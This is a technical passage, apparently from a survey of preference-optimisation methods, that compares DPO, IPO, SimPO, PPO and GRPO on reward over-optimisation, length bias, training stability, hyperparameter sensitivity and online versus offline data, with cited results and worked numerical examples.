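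Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Much like ending the run early, it only made the policy stop sooner on the same curve. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

### The same curve without a reward model

In their 2024 paper on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in direct training. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF with seven values of $\beta$ for each method. Direct methods have no proxy score to compare with a gold one, so the researchers plotted KL against how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those in the dataset.

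All three methods produced hump-shaped curves. With a small $\beta$, which allows more drift, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. After that, win rates fell while KL kept growing. No pair had yet come up twice, so repetition can't explain the decline.

Quality fell less with IPO than with the other two methods, and hardly at all on the largest model. This fits the theory that a finite target for the margin limits over-fitting. But IPO also moved the policy less at the same $\beta$, so some of its advantage may have come from not passing the point where quality peaks and starts to fall.

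The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the policy hardly affects where quality peaks. Size may have mattered here because the policy in direct training also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models made RLHF more robust.

Gao and colleagues' law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the law, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but not that exact formula.

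Developers can't tell from the usual training statistics when quality has peaked. For DPO and SLiC-HF, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO there was a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more useful. To know when to stop training, developers have to generate answers and have them judged.

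### Why the causes differ

In RLHF, the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. Direct training never scores new answers, but many policies minimise its loss, including some that favour answers nobody has judged. Developers can also make the reward model in RLHF more robust before they use it, for example by combining several models, but in DPO any error in the implicit reward is already an error in the policy.

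Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the decline to the squared-margin penalty that Tang and colleagues identified in the DPO loss. This penalty pushes in the same direction as a KL penalty when the policy generates the answers during training, but when the answers come from the reference model, this holds only while the policy stays close to that model. Further away, the penalty also lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and this effect strengthens as the policy drifts. In a toy problem with four answers, the two penalties sometimes pushed in opposite directions when $\beta$ was small.

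Their remedy is to multiply each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

This weights each pair in proportion to how likely the current policy is to write it. In the worked pair where the preferred answer's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected answer's fell by 3, the weight is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. In the version where they fell by 4 and 14, the weight is $e^{-18}$, so the pair has almost no effect on training. The method also caps the weights, because a few pairs could otherwise get enormous ones.

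Nguyen and colleagues report less over-optimisation than with other remedies, especially when $\beta$ is small. Some of the benefit may come from, in effect, stopping training early on each pair separately. The weights are correct only if the reference model wrote the answers, and in public datasets it often did not. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) studies that harder case theoretically.

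Another explanation is that the restraint weakens as margins grow, because the curvature of the DPO loss falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.05 at a margin of 3. According to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the TR-DPO method updates the reference model during training for this reason.

### Longer answers

Models trained with DPO start to write too much, which is the easiest failure to observe. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. Preferred answers average 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in the dialogue data, compared with 38 and 35 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made them even longer.

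The implicit reward had little or no relation to length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers that the trained policy wrote. The bias was therefore mostly invisible in the training data, much as a reward model's errors in RLHF appear mainly on new answers.

Park and colleagues put a price on length. They subtracted $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and repeated the DPO derivation. The result is length-regularised DPO:

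$$-\log \sigma\big(m_\theta + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.01, then at the start of training a pair with a preferred answer of 150 tokens and a rejected one of 100 gets a weight of 0.38, instead of DPO's 0.5. Swapping the lengths raises the weight to 0.62. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

In a two-pass run on the dialogue data, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of the first pass, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The length-regularised model improved steadily and ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO gained quickly by exploiting GPT-4's bias towards long answers and then failed to learn subtler features of the data.

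That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that length causes the whole decline. When Rafailov and colleagues tried the same penalty on Reddit summaries, quality still rose and then fell, and over-optimisation may even have been worse. At low KL, the penalised model also had a lower win rate than the ordinary one. The penalty changes how the policy over-optimises, but quality can still fall for reasons unrelated to length.

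A related method changes how the loss calculates an answer's likelihood, to separate a preference for verbosity from other preferences. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the method made answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance.

### Dividing by length

Length-normalised DPO, which Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and LFM2 use, works with the implicit reward per token:

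$$m_\theta = \frac{\hat r_\theta(x, y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x, y_l)}{|y_l|}$$

Suppose a 200-token answer has a log-ratio of 10 and a 50-token answer has a log-ratio of 5. Ordinary DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1 gives them implicit rewards of 1.0 and 0.5. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens, so with $\beta$ at 5, a common setting, the rewards are 0.25 and 0.5. Small changes per token no longer add up to a high reward just because the answer is long.

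The benefit of length normalisation seems to be small. In *FuseChat-3.0* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model averaged 42.6 before training, 46.2 after DPO and 47.3 after length-normalised DPO, with most of the extra gain in maths and coding. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), plain length normalisation scored 0.4 to 1.6 points below ordinary DPO on the first version of AlpacaEval, across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. That test doesn't correct for the length of answers, so it may favour wordier models. Adding a regularisation term raised the normalised method's scores on all three models, and the method then beat ordinary DPO on one of them.

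### SimPO

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also averages over tokens, but drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that DPO optimises the wrong quantity. A model generating text tends towards answers with a high average log-probability per token, whereas DPO's implicit reward compares an answer's probability with the reference model's. Among the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half had a *lower* average log-probability for the preferred answer. SimPO uses that average as the reward and requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

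$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

For example, suppose the preferred answer has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and the rejected one −0.8, with $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1. The rewards are −1.0 and −1.6, so the preferred answer leads by 0.6. This lead is 0.4 less than $\gamma$, and the loss is 0.91. The loss keeps falling even after the lead passes $\gamma$, so SimPO, unlike IPO, has no finite target for the lead.

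Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and length-regularised DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length.

| Starting model | DPO | Length-regularised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

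Length normalisation was the most important part. Without it, the first Mistral model's score fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the score to 16.8%.

These results are for well-tuned final models, so they don't show whether SimPO prevents the decline. The experiments with $\gamma$ suggest that it does not. As Meng and colleagues raised $\gamma$, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. The preferred answers also became less likely, and very large margins could make the model degenerate. SimPO has no reference model in its loss, so it relies on a low learning rate and varied data to limit drift. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse.

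### Tests from 2025 and 2026

SimPO's lead over DPO shrinks when both are tuned equally carefully. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight direct methods, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates in each setting. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the two public datasets that Meng and colleagues had used for Llama 3. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO 19.0%, each with a margin of error of about two points. Meng and colleagues had found a 7.5-point gap with Llama 3. In summarising Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods beat the dataset's own summaries in 90% to 93% of comparisons.

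Whether a method compares the two answers in a pair did matter on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and on Mistral 7B. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, which do this, beat four methods that separately raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one. On maths, with Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the methods that compare answers did as well as the others or better.

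Quality still peaks in newer models, but when it peaks depends on the task. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, the developers varied the number of delta-learning pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on the 2024 AIME maths competition were still rising at that point. The developers therefore tune the size of the dataset, as they do the learning rate.

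Some of the continued gain in maths may come from length, since longer answers leave more room for working. In a fifth of the delta-learning pairs, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat prompts, the team therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered the DPO model's benchmark scores, especially in maths, but staff who tried both models almost always preferred the more concise one. The more concise model also gave better results after reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* suggests that concise answers make better use of the 8,000 tokens the model could write in that stage. Runs that began from the wordier model tended to show signs of instability or decline sooner. The DPO checkpoint with the best scores may therefore be the wrong one to use for reinforcement learning.

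Penalising length does not always help a large model. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on a 300-billion-parameter Ling model, describes an early experiment in which ordinary DPO beat length-regularised DPO, particularly in maths and coding. The penalty may have discouraged useful working as well as padding. The report gives no curve of quality against KL, so it does not show whether a model of that size declines later than a small one.

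### Comparing methods at equal KL

A comparison at a single $\beta$ may measure one method before its peak and another well after it. A fairer test would start every method from the same model and data, vary $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training, and plot the best quality each method reaches at each level of KL. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted such curves for the direct methods. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the methods that compare answers scored higher, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

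Researchers would also need to measure KL on answers that the trained policy writes. Meng and colleagues measured it on preferred answers from held-out data, which can miss probability that has moved to answers outside the dataset. KL also adds up over tokens, so a policy with a KL of 0.05 per token has a total KL of 5 on 100-token answers and 10 on 200-token answers. Researchers should report KL both per token and per answer, use a judge that corrects for length, and choose checkpoints on different prompts from those used for the final scores.

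Researchers could compare direct methods with RLHF by labelling pairs of responses with a gold reward model, then training DPO on those pairs and PPO against a proxy reward model trained on the same pairs. The film-review experiment of 2023 came close to this design, because a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, but it used a small model and short texts.

Even then, equal KL would not mean equal optimisation. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling, where choosing the best of 1,000 answers amounts to a KL of only about 5.9. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

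## Which approach is less stable to train?

PPO is usually less stable to train than DPO because it learns from noisy samples and relies on a value model that is trained at the same time. These can make a run collapse partway through. DPO minimises a classification loss on fixed data, but poorly chosen settings can still leave the model worse than it was before training.

### Why PPO's updates are noisy

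PPO estimates its gradient from sampled answers. In the simplest version of this estimate, each answer contributes its reward times the gradient of its log-probability:

$$r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a policy gives answers A and B with equal probability, and their rewards are 101 and 100. If training adjusts only A's score, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Each step is the reward times this gradient, so sampling A gives a step of +50.5 and sampling B gives −50. The average is +0.25, which correctly favours A, but the noise in the average takes about 40,000 samples to shrink to that size.

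Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from both rewards turns both steps into +0.25. The average step stays the same and the noise disappears.

Rafailov and colleagues connect this problem to $Z(x)$, the normalising sum that cancels in DPO. Minimising the KL divergence between the policy and the best policy $\pi^*$ amounts to maximising the RLHF objective with $\beta \log Z(x)$ subtracted from the reward. The subtraction doesn't change which policy is best, but without it the gradient can have high variance. In the example, if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model also gives each answer half the time, $\beta \log Z(x)$ is 100.62. Subtracting it gives steps of 0.19 and 0.31, which still average 0.25.

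For a real language model, developers have to estimate this term. Some earlier work used the reward of one human-written answer as the baseline, a very rough estimate. PPO normally uses a value model instead, which Rafailov and colleagues note can be hard to train. The value model has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, while the policy that will finish the answer keeps changing. If it predicts 2 for a prompt whose answers all earn 1, every answer gets a negative advantage, and PPO makes all of them less likely.

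This account explains why DPO needs no baseline, but Rafailov and colleagues did not run an experiment to isolate the effect of the missing term. Xu and colleagues' results on code are consistent with the account, since rescaling the advantages fixed a failing PPO run.

### What remains without a value model

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO replace the value model with a comparison between several answers to the same prompt. With $k$ answers, RLOO's baseline for each one is the average reward of the others. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, $\bar r$, and divides by its standard deviation, $s$:

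$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

If one of four sampled programs passes its tests and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, RLOO gives it an advantage of 1 and the others −0.33. GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. Both methods calculate the baseline from the sampled rewards, which removes the value network and its errors, but an estimate from a few samples is still noisy. If all four programs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can magnify trivial differences. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, even if the 0.01 difference is noise.

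*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the same tuning budget, trying three learning rates, three strengths of the KL penalty and three values of a setting specific to each algorithm. REINFORCE uses the simple estimate above, and the version of DPO tested collected new preferences during training. The table shows how often a larger Gemma model preferred each method's best result to the SFT model.

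| Method | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so the sampling error is about plus or minus seven points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. GRPO's lead over PPO on summaries is still too large to be due to chance. It supports the argument Ahmadian and colleagues made in 2024 that simpler algorithms such as REINFORCE and RLOO can outperform PPO on language models. But these are best results, so they don't show how often each method fails.

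Reinforcement learning can collapse even when it doesn't use a value model. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with three versions of the GRPO loss. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 31.2% of the problems before training. It reached 58.0% with a loss calculated token by token and 39.6% with one calculated over whole answers, but fell to 5.2% with the third version, CISPO. All three runs used the same learning rate and no KL penalty, so different settings might have prevented the collapse.

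### The "3D-properties" of DPO

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *3D-Properties* that DPO has a built-in instability with three symptoms: the probability of rejected answers drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing those answers, and probability disperses to unseen answers. The third symptom is the likelihood displacement discussed earlier, which they trace to the relative size of two gradients.

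Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers. The slope of $\log \pi$ is $1/\pi$, so the slopes of the DPO loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_l}$$

where $m$ is the margin. The pull on the rejected answer is larger by the factor $\pi_w/\pi_l$. If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.003, the factor is 100. With $\beta$ below 1, the pull on the rejected answer grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, while the pull on the preferred answer vanishes.

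However, training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. The network outputs a score, or logit, for each token, and a token's probability $p$ changes with its own score at the rate $p(1-p)$. This cancels the $1/p$. For a preferred token with probability $p_w$ and a rejected one with probability $p_l$, the slopes with respect to their scores are

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(1-p_w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(1-p_l)$$

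DPO's gradients with respect to the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens can't exceed $\beta$ in size, and both shrink as the margin between the two responses grows. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected token 0.003, the gradient for the rejected token is only 1.4 times as large. The ordinary SFT loss also has a slope of size $1/p$ with respect to probability, so a steep slope of this kind doesn't by itself make training unstable.

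Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients on individual tokens are of similar size, but maintain that the problem still affects whole answers. Some imbalance remains between tokens. If the preferred token already has a probability of 0.95, the pull on a rare rejected token is 20 times as strong as the pull on the preferred one. This is because the preferred token has little left to gain, not because the rejected one is rare.

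They also argue that reward models avoid the problem, because the gradients of the reward-model loss with respect to the two scores are equal in size. But the same is true of the DPO loss with respect to its implicit rewards. Any real difference between the two methods would have to come from how the networks produce these rewards. In DPO, for example, the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, whereas a reward model's scores have no such constraint.

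### What the 3D-properties experiments found

Yan and colleagues first used DPO to train a small network to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four of the responses served as preferred answers, four as rejected ones, and two never appeared in the data. The preferred responses became more likely at first, then less likely, while the unseen ones became more likely. The preferred responses declined less when the rejected ones started out fairly likely. But the network trained on the same pairs up to 2,000 times, whereas DPO in practice often stops after one pass.

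They then trained two Baichuan2 models on maths problems, using answers from different sources. GPT-4 graded the results, and the table shows how many got full marks. The Baichuan answers all came from the 33-billion-parameter model.

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan | 32.9% | 44.2% |
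| Baichuan | Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results fit the theory well. Training made the model worse when the rejected answers came from Qwen, an unrelated model, and so were probably unlikely before training began. On the larger model, training on pairs with no Baichuan answers worked almost as well as training on pairs with only Baichuan answers, which the theory doesn't predict.

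In another test, they trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same general preference data. The reward model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs rose steadily, while DPO's fluctuated. This is direct evidence that DPO is less stable than training a reward model, but the test did not cover the reinforcement learning that follows. Ranking accuracy also poorly predicts the quality of a DPO model's answers.

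PPO did better than DPO on six of seven measures of Chinese poems and advertising slogans. Its poems scored 0.82 for following the required tone pattern, compared with 0.75 for DPO's. This result is consistent with other comparisons of the two methods, but it doesn't show that the gradients caused the gap.

Yan and colleagues' remedy, Flex-DPO, uses a smaller $\beta$ for the rejected answer, which weakens that answer's effect on training. With the preferred answer's $\beta$ at 0.1, the model wrote its best poems when the rejected answer's $\beta$ was about 0.08, and lower values made them worse. On maths, setting the rejected answer's $\beta$ to 0.01 worked better than ordinary DPO. So lowering this $\beta$ can help, but the best value depends on the task.

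### How much DPO's settings matter

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as stable and needing little tuning. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested this on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ were 295 points apart in Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. With that gap, the best version would win about 84% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was smaller, at 176 points, and the worst settings left the model with a lower rating than it had before DPO.

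Settings that worked well for one model or dataset often worked poorly for another. Across the nine combinations of settings tested on all five models, the rankings for the two smallest models tended to be the reverse of those for the three larger ones. The combination that was best overall for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion-parameter one. For the two largest models, the best of the nine combinations on Olmo 3's preference data was the worst on UltraFeedback.

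The best learning rate also depended on the goal. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it was $4 \times 10^{-7}$ for chat and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for a group of fixed tests, including maths and science questions. On the Olmo data, the best $\beta$ for the overall average was always 0.01, the smallest value Mahadik and colleagues tried, so the true optimum may be lower. The best $\beta$ values in Tang and colleagues' summarisation runs were up to a thousand times larger.

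Each combination had only one run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Li found that training a 3-billion-parameter model twice with DPO, changing only the random seed, produced models that solved 16.5% and 12.4% of the maths problems.

Extra passes through the data can also reduce performance. In Pipano and colleagues' summarisation runs, DPO's win rate fell by 17 points between the first pass and the fourth.

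The starting model, which normally also serves as the reference, matters most when it is poorly prepared. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model different amounts of SFT before direct training. With 5% to 10% of the SFT data, the direct methods reached at least 95% of their full performance. With less data, DPO and IPO tended to do better than methods without a reference model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise warns that SimPO, which has no reference model, over-fits if trained to convergence.

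These studies don't measure PPO's sensitivity to its settings in as much detail. Spangher and colleagues list the best settings for each algorithm, but not how much worse it did with the others. Most algorithms did best at or near the lowest learning rate in the search, $10^{-7}$, so smaller updates helped both reinforcement learning and direct training.

### Do newer losses beat DPO when tuning is equal?

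Many newer losses are meant to be more robust than DPO, but they often add settings of their own. According to *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), KTO has three: $\beta$, a weight for good answers and a weight for bad ones. α-DPO blends DPO with SimPO to try to reduce sensitivity to such settings, but the blend also has a setting.

Leaving a setting untuned can determine the result of a comparison. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added a tunable $\beta$ to two methods that lacked one, the win rate on summaries rose by 7 points for ORPO and by 43 for ASFT, a related method. After tuning all eight methods over similar ranges, they found little or no advantage over DPO.

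*PORT* (2024) also tuned each method separately, on pairs in which the rejected solution was a correct one with some digits changed. On GSM8K, DPO solved 58.9% of the problems, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%. The test has 1,319 problems, so DPO's lead over IPO could be due to chance. In Spangher and colleagues' benchmark, IPO matched DPO on summaries but did much worse on dialogue, and KTO and SLiC did worse than DPO on both.

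The largest comparison is less fair because it used default settings instead of tuning each loss. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each, and no alternative was significantly better than DPO. SimPO came last, 11.5 points below DPO, but it ran with $\beta$ at 0.1, while the SimPO paper used values of 2 and above. On a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first, partly because it was better at putting answers in the required format.

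Li's test could also have missed real improvements. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, and DPO-Positive averaged 3.9 more, but neither lead passed the strict threshold needed for 19 comparisons. The study therefore gives no good reason to replace DPO. Together, this study and the tuned comparisons suggest that time spent tuning DPO will usually improve results more than switching to a newer loss.

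### Repeated rounds with noisy labels

Iterative DPO adds another source of instability if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. The penalty then restrains only the latest step, and the total drift from the original model can keep growing. If every round reached its exact optimum, the policy after three rounds would be

$$\pi_3(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y) + r_3(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

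where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the rewards implied by each round's labels. If the three rewards are the same, this equals a single round with $\beta$ divided by three. Any error that recurs in every round also counts three times.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested how wrong labels affect a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In each new round, the latest model wrote answers, a reward model labelled them, and the researchers reversed a fixed share of the labels at random. Their method, TPMM-DPO, makes the next reference model by taking a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far. It learns the averaging weights from the preference data, with an added term that stops one model from dominating. The table shows win rates against the SFT model.

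| Labels reversed | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Iterative DPO | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| None | TPMM-DPO | 58.2% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | Iterative DPO | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 10% | TPMM-DPO | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | Iterative DPO | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 30% | TPMM-DPO | 53.0% | 57.4% | 58.9% |

With clean labels, iterative DPO kept improving over three rounds, so updating the reference model did not by itself cause a decline in that time. With 10% of labels reversed, quality peaked in the second round and then fell by 1.8 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 prompts. The win rate on UltraFeedback prompts, which were not used in training, fell more clearly, from 57.4% to 51.1%. Fu and Xue also reversed 50% and 70% of labels, but those results are weak evidence about accumulating noise, because at 50% the labels carry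 no information and at 70% most are wrong.

Averaging the models with equal rather than learned weights gave 63.7% in the third round with 10% noise. So nearly half of TPMM-DPO's gain over iterative DPO came from equal averaging, which may work by keeping the reference closer to the original model. Keeping the SFT model as the reference in every round would be a simpler way to do that, but Fu and Xue did not test it. Robust DPO, which corrects the loss for wrong labels, reached 65.9%.

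### Which failures show in the training curves

Some collapses are obvious during training. In Li's CISPO runs, PPO-style clipping affected 73% to 85% of the updates, and the KL divergence became undefined. An unusual loss curve doesn't always mean a bad model, though. The loss of one DPO alternative, SPPO, rose to 84, yet its models solved 52.6% of the maths problems, slightly more than the DPO models did.

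Spangher and colleagues found that some models earned high rewards while repeatedly giving the same output, a failure known as mode collapse. When asked for a summary, one failed model repeated the fragment "increa" dozens of times. Such a collapse can go unnoticed in reward curves, but comparing the rewards with an independent judge's win rates revealed it.

DPO's training curves are just as unreliable. In Fu and Xue's runs with 10% of labels reversed, the gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers kept growing even though the third round's answers were worse. The gap fluctuated visibly only when they reversed 30% of labels. Mahadik and colleagues found that choosing settings by the lowest validation loss gave results about halfway between the best and the worst. For the smallest model, the settings with the lowest validation loss were the worst for chat.

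Developers therefore need to generate and judge answers during training, but they don't have to finish every run. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training already resembled the final ranking, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the settings that led at that point were also the best at the end.

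## How much of the gap comes from using a fixed dataset?

Ordinary DPO differs from PPO both in its loss and in the source of its answers. DPO contrasts two answers from a fixed dataset, while PPO scores answers the policy has just written. If PPO comes out ahead, either difference could be the cause. Researchers can separate the two by changing one at a time:

| Loss | Fixed answers (offline) | Fresh answers (online) |
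|---|---|---|
| Imitate the better answer | SFT on preferred answers | The same, on new samples |
| Contrast two answers | DPO, IPO | Online DPO, online IPO |
| Policy gradient | No standard version | PPO, GRPO |

Comparing results within a row shows the effect of the source of the answers, and comparing results within a column shows the effect of the loss. Most comparisons of DPO with PPO change both the source and the loss.

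### The same loss with fixed and fresh answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared offline and online training using the same IPO loss, changing only the answers. They relabelled every pair in four public datasets of summaries and dialogue with an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model and treated its labels as correct. Offline IPO trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. For online IPO, they first trained a preference model of the same size on the same pairs, then used it to label answers that the policy generated during training. Online training therefore had no extra information about the golden model's preferences.

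Online IPO still did better. At equal KL divergence its policies generally had higher win rates, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The lead was clearest for summaries and helpful dialogue. Uneven tuning can't explain it, because the researchers tried many settings for offline IPO and only one for online IPO. They then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
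|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Train offline on all the answers from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The fixed answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| The preference model classifies pairs better than the policy does | Measure both, and compare accuracy with win rate | True, but accuracy hardly predicts win rate |
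| The contrastive loss is at fault | Imitate the better of two answers instead | The gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policy is too small | Use policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrows slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the recorded answers in their original order reproduced the online run, but training on the same answers in random order gave much worse results. Shuffling did harm only when it was extensive. It seems to matter that each batch comes from a policy close to the current one.

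However, shuffled data worked about as well as online training when the policy simply imitated the better answer. It also closed much of the gap on two of three tasks when the policies were larger. Coverage may therefore matter more for large models than the main result suggests.

The classification result helps explain why DPO's training statistics are poor indicators of answer quality. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better answers.

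Tang and colleagues also looked for fixed data that would work better, and got the best results from pairs in which at least one answer came from the SFT model. Pairs from two later stages of an online run did worse, even though the answers were better and the two stages differed in quality. A team that can't sample during training should therefore start with answers typical of its own SFT model. Such answers help but aren't strictly required, since Delta learning shows that pairs from unrelated models can work too.

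### When fresh answers help

The benefit depends on how far the policy has to move. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using rewards based on length. In one task, the shortest answer was best, so the policy had to move a long way. In another, the best length was 203 tokens, the average in the data, so the policy hardly had to move. A reward model learned each rule from preference pairs.

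The researchers kept the size of each update at 64 answers but varied how many answers the policy wrote before training on them. When it wrote 64, every update used fresh answers, but when it wrote 256, the later updates used answers written before the policy's most recent changes. PPO learned faster to write short answers when its samples were fresher, but freshness made little difference in the 203-token task.

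Repeatedly sampling new answers from the policy during training lets it change in stages. A policy whose answers average 203 tokens will sometimes write one of 150. Once training has made answers of that length common, the policy will sometimes write one of 100, and so on. In a fixed dataset of answers typical of the reference model, very short answers remain rare however long training lasts.

Reusing answers for several updates did less harm than using stale ones. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one, probably because clipping limits the influence of answers that no longer fit the policy. Training that imitated the best of several answers, which has no clipping, worked better with two updates per batch than with one, but many updates made it worse.

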